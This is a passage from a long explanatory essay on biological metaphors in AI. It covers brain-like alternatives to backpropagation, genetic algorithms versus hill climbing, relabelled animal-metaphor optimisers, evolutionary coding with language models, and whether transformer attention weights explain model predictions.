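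Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layer below, which keep changing as that layer learns. The deeper layers also come to represent different inputs in nearly the same way, and the local goal does not separate them again. Backpropagation does, because two inputs that need different answers produce different errors at the output. The mathematical proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold through a long training run, but one of the experiments tests the locality requirement directly. They divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let errors flow within a block but not between blocks. Accuracy was 53.0% with one layer per block, 67.6% with three, 76.2% with six, and 78.7% with all twelve layers in one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from preventing errors from passing between layers,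 which is the part of the design that biology had motivated.

For decades, Hinton treated backpropagation's mismatch with the brain as a sign that something was wrong with the method. By 2023, the year he left Google, he was telling interviewers that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses, and he gave this as one reason for his new alarm about AI.

### Spiking networks

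Spiking networks copy more of the nerve cell than any other widely studied design. Each unit adds up its input over time, while the total slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a single pulse and resets. This adds time to the all-or-none neuron of 1943, but it also brings back that neuron's training problem, because a pulse has no useful slope for gradient-based methods to follow.

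Most researchers get around this with a surrogate gradient. The network sends real pulses on the forward pass, but for the backward pass the programmer replaces the jump with a smooth curve and runs backpropagation as usual. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, a spiking network called QKFormer, trained this way, classifies 85.65% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 65 million weights, about as well as modest non-spiking networks of similar size. Biologists have measured a different rule, which strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Networks trained by that rule alone have classified 95% of handwritten digits correctly but have not reached comparable accuracy on large image collections. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) describes a newer spike-based rule that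 meets five criteria of plausibility and has so far performed about as well as backpropagation on small images.

The engineering argument for spiking networks is that they could save energy. A unit that rarely fires can use little power if the chip can skip work while the unit is inactive. Today's AI chips mostly can't, because they are built for large, dense matrix multiplications. Spiking networks may still prove useful on other hardware, but that will depend on their measured power consumption, not on how closely they resemble nerve cells.

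### Borrowings that worked

Convolution is the clearest case of an idea that came from biology. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one small patch of the visual field, and others tolerated small shifts in the edge's position. Kunihiko Fukushima built alternating layers of both kinds into a network, the neocognitron, in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design with backpropagation. Engineers borrowed only the small patches and the layers from the cat's visual cortex. A convolutional network also uses one set of weights at every position, so it looks for the same small pattern everywhere in the image. This sharing has no biological support, as Bartunov and colleagues point out, because many separate neurons would need precisely equal synapses, but it is much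 of what makes the method practical, since it greatly reduces the number of weights to learn.

With rectified linear units, biology supplied mainly a justification. Such a unit outputs its input sum when that is positive, and otherwise 0:

f(s) = max(0, s)

In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio argued that the rectified linear unit was a better model of real neurons than the smooth curves then in use, partly because most cortical cells are silent at any moment. They also argued mathematically that error signals pass back through these units more easily. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so an error signal passing back through ten layers of sigmoids can shrink by a factor of about a million from the slopes alone. The slope of a rectified unit is 1 whenever the unit is active. Vinod Nair and Hinton had already used these units in 2010, and had derived them with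 little reference to neuroscience. Neither the argument about slopes nor the good experimental results depend on any claim about neurons. Many later networks use variants whose output can dip slightly below zero, though a firing rate can't be negative.

Dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half, for each training example, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. When Hinton and his colleagues described it in detail in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that are useful in many combinations. They also explained it statistically, as a way of averaging a great many networks with little computation. Hinton separately traced the idea to his bank, where the tellers kept changing. He supposed this was because fraud would require them to cooperate. Biology was one of several analogies for dropout, and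 the name does not come from it.

Researchers first used experience replay for practical reasons and compared it to the brain later. In this method, a program that learns by trial and error stores its past experiences and trains on them again in random order. Long-Ji Lin introduced it in 1992 because experiences are hard to obtain and using each only once is wasteful. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the animal explored fired together again while it slept. DeepMind's researchers called replay "biologically inspired" in their 2015 paper on an Atari-playing program, but the practical reason they gave for using it was that shuffling breaks up the correlations between successive moments of a game.

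Four successes are weak evidence of how often such borrowing works, because nobody has counted the failures. The essay *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* points out that brain-inspired ideas that fail rarely get published, and that even when one succeeds, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the inspiration and how much from the months of tuning that followed.

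### What the demand cost

Biological plausibility is a fair demand to make of models meant to explain the brain, and it has led to feedback alignment and to the search for cells that signal errors. According to *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, experimenters have found such cells in mice, monkeys, humans and birds. Whether the brain learns by something like backpropagation is still an open question. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares the backward signals of artificial networks with human brain responses, and finds that the responses do not follow the top-down order that backpropagation would produce. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that networks with random weights matched early visual cortex better than trained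 ones did, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons.

Bartunov and colleagues add that a theory of learning in the brain must explain how people learn difficult things. By that standard, a learning rule that matches every detail of the synapse but cannot learn to classify photographs is also unrealistic. They note that research using backpropagation to understand the brain declined sharply from the mid-1990s to 2010. If Crick's objections contributed to that decline, they may have held back neuroscience more than they did AI.

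Few people building systems obeyed the demand, though the language results suggest that obeying it would have badly set back their work. Engineers used backpropagation throughout, from LeCun's digit readers to today's language models. Neural networks did fall out of favour in the 1990s and 2000s, but their critics usually cited slow training, small data sets and the success of rival methods with cleaner mathematics. The main loss was the time researchers spent on brain-like learning rules in the hope of building better machines, and many of them wanted to understand the brain anyway.

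Some of that time may still prove well spent, for reasons that don't depend on any resemblance to the brain. Described simply as layer-by-layer training, forward-forward gives us no reason to expect better accuracy, but it still saves memory because the computer need not store every layer's output for a backward pass. Gong and colleagues cut that storage from 150 megabytes to 1.25 megabytes on one small network and lost just under four percentage points of accuracy. An engineer with a very small chip might accept that trade.

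## Genetic algorithms and the optimisers named after animals

The researchers who developed genetic algorithms set out to copy evolution by natural selection, whereas engineers who built neural networks mostly ignored the demand that their networks resemble the brain. A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution, such as a workable timetable or an effective antenna shape. It needs only a way to score each candidate, not a gradient to follow. John Holland, an American computer scientist, set out the theory in 1975 and gave a central role to crossover, the algorithm's version of sexual reproduction. Many researchers came to expect crossover to make genetic algorithms better than simpler methods. In the early 1990s Holland and two colleagues tested this expectation on a problem designed to favour genetic algorithms, and the expectation proved wrong.

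### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm usually represents each candidate as a string of 0s and 1s, which stand for the genes on a chromosome. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Create a population of random strings.
2. Give each string a score, its fitness.
3. Copy the fitter strings and discard the less fit ones (selection).
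4. Cut pairs of strings at the same point and swap the ends (crossover). Cut after the fourth bit, 11110010 and 00101111 become 11111111 and 00100010.
5. Flip a few bits at random (mutation).
6. Return to step 2 with the new population.

Holland analysed this procedure using patterns he called schemas. The schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\* matches every 8-bit string that begins with two 1s, because each asterisk can be either digit. Each 8-bit string matches 256 schemas, so scoring it provides a little evidence about all of them. Holland proved that, under certain assumptions, schemas of above-average fitness spread exponentially through the population. But his theorem doesn't cover how new schemas arise, and the only effect of crossover it includes is breaking up good ones.

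The building-block hypothesis was meant to fill this gap. It holds that crossover joins short, fit schemas from different parents into longer, fitter ones. This led to what Mitchell and her co-authors called a "folk theorem", that genetic algorithms will beat hill climbing on a wide range of difficult problems. (A hill climber repeatedly makes a small change to a single candidate and keeps the change if the score is good enough.) They found no firm theoretical grounding for the folk theorem. In Hesse's terms, the usefulness of crossover to a search program was a neutral feature, but many people treated it as known.

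### The Royal Road

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed test problems that should have offered crossover a "royal road" to the best solution. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all its bits are 1s and 0 otherwise, so a perfect string scores 64. Crossover can combine complete blocks from both parents. A hill climber that flips one bit at a time gets no points for a block until all eight bits are 1s.

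In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest describe three hill climbers used as competitors. Steepest-ascent climbing tries flipping each of the 64 bits and keeps the flip that raises the score most. Next-ascent climbing keeps the first flip that raises the score. Both restart from a new random string when no flip helps. Random-mutation climbing flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

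Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1994) ran the comparison on R1 in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* and averaged the results over 200 runs. They counted how many strings each method had to score, since scoring takes most of the time in real applications.

| Method | Average number of evaluations to reach the perfect string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
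| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never within 256,000 |

They had expected two of the hill climbers to fail, but had not expected the third to be nearly ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. The results depended on how each climber treats a flip that leaves the score unchanged. Steepest-ascent and next-ascent climbing reject it, so they can complete a block only if it is a single bit short. To reach the perfect string, they would have to start with at least seven 1s in every block, which happens about once in 430 billion random strings. Random-mutation climbing accepts the flip, so its incomplete blocks change at random until one happens to fill with 1s. From then on, the program rejects any flip that would break that block.

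The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its third block before any other string has completed a block. Selection makes many copies of it, including the 0s in its other blocks. Soon most of the population has the same 0s, especially near the third block, because crossover seldom separates neighbouring bits. Crossover between nearly identical strings then produces almost nothing new. The designers had copied this inefficiency from evolution along with its strengths, since in living populations, too, a useless gene variant can spread because it lies next to a useful one.

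### When crossover would pay

To estimate the hill climber's speed, let K be the number of bits in a block and N the number of blocks.

1. A block that changes at random needs slightly more than 2ᴷ flips, on average, to become all 1s. For K = 8, 2ᴷ is 256 and the exact average is 301.2.
2. While all the blocks are incomplete, every flip changes one of them, and the first is complete after roughly 2ᴷ evaluations.
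3. Once m blocks are complete, flips inside them are wasted. Only a share (N − m)/N of the flips are useful, so the next block takes N/(N − m) times as long.

Adding up the times for all the blocks gives

2ᴷ · N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 2ᴷ · N · (ln N + γ)

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For R1 this is 256 × 8 × (2.079 + 0.577), or about 5,400 evaluations. With 301.2 in place of 256 and the fractions added exactly, the estimate is 6,549, reasonably close to the measured 6,179. The last block alone takes more than a third of the time, because by then seven flips in eight land in finished blocks.

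For comparison, Mitchell and colleagues worked out how fast a genetic algorithm could be if crossover did exactly what the hypothesis promised. Their idealised version draws an entirely new random string each time. Whenever the string contains a complete block that is still missing, crossover immediately adds that block to a saved string. Every draw tests all eight blocks at once, so no evaluation is wasted on finished ones, and the expected number is

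2ᴷ · (ln N + γ)

which is about 680 for R1, or N times fewer than the hill climber needs. Nobody could use this program in practice, because it has to know in advance which blocks it is looking for. But it sets a limit on how fast a real genetic algorithm can be, and it suggests what such an algorithm would need:

- enough variety in the population for different strings to provide independent trials
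- selection strong enough to preserve a good block, but too weak to let its hitchhikers take over
- crossover frequent enough to join good blocks soon after they appear
- enough blocks for a saving of N times to matter

These conditions partly conflict. Frequent mutation, for example, maintains variety but also destroys finished blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tried to balance them in a modified problem with 16 blocks, where each stage of assembly raised a string's score only slightly, making it less likely to take over the population. This time the genetic algorithm assembled pairs of blocks and groups of four much faster than random-mutation climbing did, and it got as far as a group of four about twice as often. These were preliminary results from 37 runs, and neither method reached the next stage within a million evaluations.

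So crossover can help, but only on problems that can be divided into suitable parts, and only if selection is adjusted accordingly. The results on R1 refute the general expectation that crossover helps wherever there are building blocks to combine. They come from an artificial problem and one simple form of the algorithm, so we can't tell from them how often crossover slowed down practical work.

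The name "hill climbing" also makes the contest look more like a defeat for evolution than it was. Random-mutation climbing could also be described as evolution with one parent and one child in each generation. It has inheritance, mutation and selection, and lacks only a population and sex. Evolution strategies, which the German engineers Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1960s and 1970s, start from a similar idea. In the (μ + λ) version, μ parents produce λ offspring, and the best μ of the parents and offspring survive. Each candidate is a list of ordinary numbers, and mutation usually adds a small random amount to each number. According to *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022), mutation is the most important component of these methods, and most recent versions treat recombination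 as optional. Rechenberg and Schwefel's successors could therefore use the same biological metaphor as Holland without keeping crossover.

### Wolves, moths and cuckoos

Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies are metaheuristics, general recipes for searching that people can adapt to many problems. Since about 2000, researchers have published a stream of new ones named after animals. One of the most cited is the grey wolf optimiser of 2014, which Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors compared with particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995. In a particle swarm, each candidate is a point x that moves with a velocity v:

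v ← ωv + φ₁a(p − x) + φ₂b(l − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position the particle has visited, l is the best position its neighbours have found, a and b are random, and ω, φ₁ and φ₂ are settings. Each particle keeps some of its old motion and is pulled towards p and l.

In the grey wolf optimiser, the alpha, beta and delta wolves are the three best candidates. For every candidate, the algorithm computes three points, each based on one of these leaders, and moves the candidate to their average. A 2011 version of particle swarm optimisation already used an average of three points, calculated from the particle's current position, its own best position and its neighbours' best. The grey wolf version uses the same three leaders for the whole population, so all the candidates crowd into one area. Its designers admitted that their first version tended to get stuck, and added a random disturbance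 that shrinks during the run. They explained the disturbance as wolves spreading out to look for better prey. Their account of how wolves hunt has seven steps, but spreading out is not one of them, and the algorithm includes only two.

The moth-flame algorithm copies an even less promising behaviour, since a moth circling a lamp has been diverted from its course. Its designer found that candidate solutions tied to fixed "flames" soon got trapped, and solved this by reassigning them to different flames during the run. As with the wolves, the program improved when its designer departed from the animal's behaviour.

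Cuckoo search, published in 2009, borrows from birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. In *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) analysed the code its designers released. The program adds random amounts to each candidate solution, mostly small but occasionally very large, and keeps the new version if it is better. This is a (μ + λ) evolution strategy, a method from 1981. The program then changes some of each candidate's numbers by adding a random fraction of the difference between the corresponding numbers in two other candidates. This step is from differential evolution, published in 1997.

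The cuckoo metaphor does not describe the program. The search depends on a rule that selects the best eggs for the next generation, but nothing in the designers' account of cuckoos corresponds to it. The published description also differs from the code. In the description, a new candidate competes with a randomly chosen one, while in the code it competes with its own parent. By January 2022 the two main articles on cuckoo search had more than 8,700 citations in total.

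*Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) counts more than 500 published metaphor-based algorithms. It lists fifteen, including the grey wolf and cuckoo methods, that researchers have found to be trivial modifications or relabelled versions of older ones. Nobody has analysed most of the others so closely, and critics naturally start with the suspicious ones, so 500 is not a count of proven duplicates. Honest work can also end in duplication. The designers of biogeography-based optimisation, a method modelled on how species spread between islands, later showed that it was a generalised form of a genetic algorithm.

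In a 2022 open letter, more than 90 researchers asked journals to reject such papers unless they used standard terminology, contributed a useful new concept, justified the metaphor and made fair comparisons. The demand for standard terminology would make the rename test an editorial policy. According to Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors, the number of new algorithms has kept growing steadily since then. They blame pressure to publish and experiments that compare new methods with outdated or badly tuned rivals on easy problems. The metaphors make it easier to present old methods as new, because readers have to translate the unfamiliar vocabulary before they can recognise the method.

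Biological metaphors therefore affected crossover and the grey wolf optimiser differently. People kept crossover in their programs because evolution has it, and others could test that design constraint by removing it. If we remove the word "wolf" from the grey wolf optimiser, the program runs exactly as before but loses its claim to be new. A metaphor of this second kind does little harm to any one program, but it makes more work for the researchers who have to read about, compare and teach hundreds of such programs.

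Ant colony optimisation uses an animal metaphor that passes the same test. When real ants find food, they leave a chemical trail that other ants follow. In the program, simulated ants build routes through a network, choosing links at random but favouring those with more "pheromone". Links on good routes gain pheromone, and all pheromone gradually evaporates. Without the metaphor, the pheromone is a table of numbers recording how useful each link has been, with older evidence counting for less. The method still makes sense when described this way, and it was new when Marco Dorigo and his colleagues introduced it in 1991. Dorigo is also a critic of the wolf and cuckoo algorithms, so he has an interest in how such methods are judged, but anyone can examine the equations and code that he and his co-authors compare.

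### Evolution with a language model

As an alternative to inventing more metaphors, *Beyond metaphors* recommends automated design, including programs in which language models write the optimisers. Some of these keep the oldest metaphor in the field. The best known system for improving programs in this way is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced at Google DeepMind. A user supplies a starting program and a way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

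1. Select a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database.
2. Put them into a prompt, with their scores and any background on the problem.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the parent's code.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store promising programs in the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49. It also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

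The system keeps inheritance, a population and selection by score. It also borrows island populations, which develop separately for a time, and keeps the best program of each of several types. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as examples of how the types can differ. Both methods help prevent the problem that slowed the genetic algorithm on R1, where the descendants of one early success took over.

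Mutation has changed most. In Darwin's theory, variation arises without regard to what the organism needs, whereas a language model's edits depend on the task, the earlier scores and everything the model learned about programming in training. Novikov and colleagues describe the language model as a replacement for handwritten mutation and crossover rules. The prompt contains several earlier programs, so the model can combine their ideas without having to cut the programs at matching points. Later papers such as *CodeEvolve* (2025) still call the language model a "mutation operator". In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving programs are mostly search methods that look for the mathematical object. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) moves further from blind variation by using language model agents to design and run experiments.

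Researchers disagree about how much the remaining evolutionary parts contribute. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, and this version did clearly worse on both problems they tried. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system of the same kind, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. The first method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

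The two sets of results are compatible if building on earlier programs helps but carefully choosing the fittest ones adds little. The evidence for this is thin, since Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In one large exception, a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while none of the three cheaper methods got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. How people state the problem can matter more than any of these differences. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, all three cheaper methods reached 0.3482.

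In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, not the product of the long accumulation of small improvements that the word "evolution" suggests, and most attempts led nowhere. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, so Pelleriti and colleagues took single programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with a standard statistical method, using 24 evaluations for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program from the full 100-step run. On similar problems, it may be better to stop the evolution early and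 tune what it has already produced.

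## Attention: a weighted average read as a mental act

The language models that AlphaEvolve uses to edit programs depend on "attention," a weighted average with a name taken from psychology. Statisticians were using a weighted average of the same form in 1964. The name encouraged people to expect that the largest weights would show which words a model had relied on, and researchers have been testing this expectation since 2019.

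### A name for a translation method

Early neural translation systems used one network to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second network to write the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a system that kept a separate list for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the system took a weighted average of these lists. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

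Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio named their system RNNsearch and called the part that scores the source words an alignment model, after a standard idea in machine translation. They introduced "attention" in a single paragraph, as an intuition. There they described a weight as reflecting the importance of a source word for the next step. They wrote that the weights implement "a mechanism of attention in the decoder", and that the decoder decides which parts of the sentence "to pay attention to".

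The paper that introduced the name "attention" also treated the weights as measures of importance, with some justification. When its system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put a large weight on "Area" when producing "zone", although the two languages order the words differently. Anyone who knows both languages can check that match, but most later uses of attention weights had no such independent check.

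### The arithmetic

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 built around this formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or special markers, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It multiplies each list by three tables of trained weights to get three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, with one row per token. The calculation has four steps:

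1. QKᵀ compares every query with every key. The computer multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, which gives a score for each pair of tokens.
2. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores would put almost all the weight on one token.
3. For each query, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
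4. Multiplying by V gives the weighted average of the values.

Suppose one query gives three words scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing these by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' values were the single numbers 10, 30 and 50, the output would be 6.7 + 7.3 + 4.5 = 18.5. The first word has the largest weight, but the second contributes more to the output because each contribution is a weight times a value.

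Each layer of a transformer runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. In a model that writes text, the calculation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it.

### How it differs from human attention

In psychology, attention is a response to limited capacity. People repeating a message played in one ear usually notice little of what a different voice says in the other. They can at least partly choose which ear to follow, and they process the neglected message less fully.

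Attention weights resemble human attention in that they change with the context and compete, since a larger weight for one token leaves less for the rest. But softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every permitted token enters the average. For this reason the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, called the name "at best a joke" and cited it as proof that AI courses should teach McDermott's critique of wishful mnemonics again. He also wrote that human attention depends on the state of the organism, whereas these weights depend only on similarity. That is slightly unfair, because in the later layers a query already contains information from the preceding text, which works a little like a current state. However, The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out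 that nothing in the formula corresponds to voluntary control, and adds that neurons could carry out such a multiplication only awkwardly.

People attend to a few things because they can't process everything, but attention in a standard transformer doesn't reduce the amount of processing. The model has to score every permitted pair of tokens before it can assign weights, including pairs that end up with almost no weight. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 permitted pairs, and a text of 2,000 tokens has about two million. Bahdanau and colleagues had already listed the need to score every pair as a drawback, though a mild one for sentences of 15 to 40 words.

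### Two papers on attention as explanation

By 2019 many papers presented heat maps of attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote a typical statement from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They tested this claim on tasks such as judging film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital notes. Their main models used a design older than the transformer, in which a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers for each word. The model based its answer on one weighted average of these lists.

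Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, and again by how strongly the output responded to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. In simpler models that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights without changing the rest of the model. In one negative film review, the model had given a large weight to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was patients the model classified as diabetic, for whom changing the weights often did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes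 were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

The recurrent network probably explains much of this. By the time the model computes its weights, the lists for "waste" and "was" both contain traces of the whole review. A heat map assigns each weight to a single word, but the weight applies to a mixture of many words. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered finished models one text at a time, and had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. They ran four tests of their own:

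- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to weight all words equally. Accuracy (here an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 for sorting hockey posts from baseball posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. Where equal weights do just as well, the task can't settle the dispute.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a good deal anyway, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives look less remarkable.
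- **Trained adversaries.** They trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word without its neighbours.

The last test produced these F1 scores:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
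|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful than the adversary's, so they must contain real information about which words matter for the task. But a word can be informative without being the reason for a particular model's answer, and Jain and Wallace had attacked the claim that attention weights reveal that reason. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted that their adversaries should concern anyone who wants one true account of a model's reasons.

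### Attention sinks

Large transformers provide a more striking counterexample. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to run language models on endless text by keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory. The perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158, which means its predictions had become useless. When they also kept the first four tokens of the text, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

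Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks, and explained them by the rule that the weights must add up to 1. Even when no earlier token is relevant, a head has to distribute its weight among the tokens, and the first tokens are available to every later one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models.

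Sinks do little harm to the average because their values are small. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the marker that opens the text, whose values are the smallest of the tokens they plotted. A large weight times a tiny value is close to zero, so the head has almost no effect. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, the opening marker gets almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt.

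Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this off switch because too much averaging would make the tokens' lists too similar. In one experiment, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker.

Anyone who read the weights as importance would conclude that a token with no content matters most to these models. Calling the weight "wasted" or "garbage" is also misleading, because it suggests a scarce resource that the model should have used for something better. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many heads specialising in sinks seem expendable, yet removing the opening marker can badly damage a model trained with it. Researchers also don't fully agree that the sink is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries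 global information that affects the output in models that process both images and text.

### Attention patterns as evidence in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use attention weights as importance scores. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, acknowledges the dispute but bases its interpretation on attention maps, arguing that they offer at least one explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention scores to explain a program's predictions of which laws are relevant to a case. It also tests the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

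Interpretability researchers now generally want a check of this kind. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses. Only an intervention can establish that an explanation is faithful. In studies from 2019, for example, researchers removed heads that put large weights on neighbouring words and found that they were among the least important.

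In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a small Llama model performed no better, and a larger Llama model may have done worse. Adding commas at clause boundaries did improve some predictions, and Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information they carry, whatever their attention weights. The evidence is limited because the models were small and every head got the same bonus.

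Attention patterns can still carry useful information. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that used only the attention patterns of models completing Java code to predict, with 55–70% accuracy, whether the code would be correct. Intervening selectively based on these patterns raised the models' accuracy by 13.6%, but intervening too often made it collapse. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic treat the attention weights themselves as needing explanation, and trace which features of two tokens produced a high score.

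### Whether the name limited design

Treating attention weights as a measure of importance has most clearly influenced how models save memory. A model that writes text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and some methods save space by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya point out that this assumes attention tracks importance. These methods will tend to keep the sinks, which is the right decision, but not because those tokens are informative.

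The rule that attention weights add up to 1 fits the idea of a limited resource, but Bahdanau and colleagues justified it by treating each weight as the probability that a translated word corresponds to a source word. Engineers have since found ways round the rule. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba multiplied each head's output by factors between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token, so that a head could switch off without a sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, while using the same number of extra parameters for more heads lowered it only to 5.953. Part of the gain came from the gate's added flexibility, so getting round the rule can't account for all of it.

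Other descriptions of the same operation suggest different improvements. Kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson introduced independently in 1964, estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones and giving more weight to similar cases:

estimate at x = Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x) / Σ K(xᵢ, x)

K measures similarity. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values*, the known values are 10 at position 2 and 20 at position 5. At position 4, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the estimate is about 19.5. If K is e^(q·k/√d), where q is a query, k is a key and d is their dimension, this weighted average is the transformer's attention formula.

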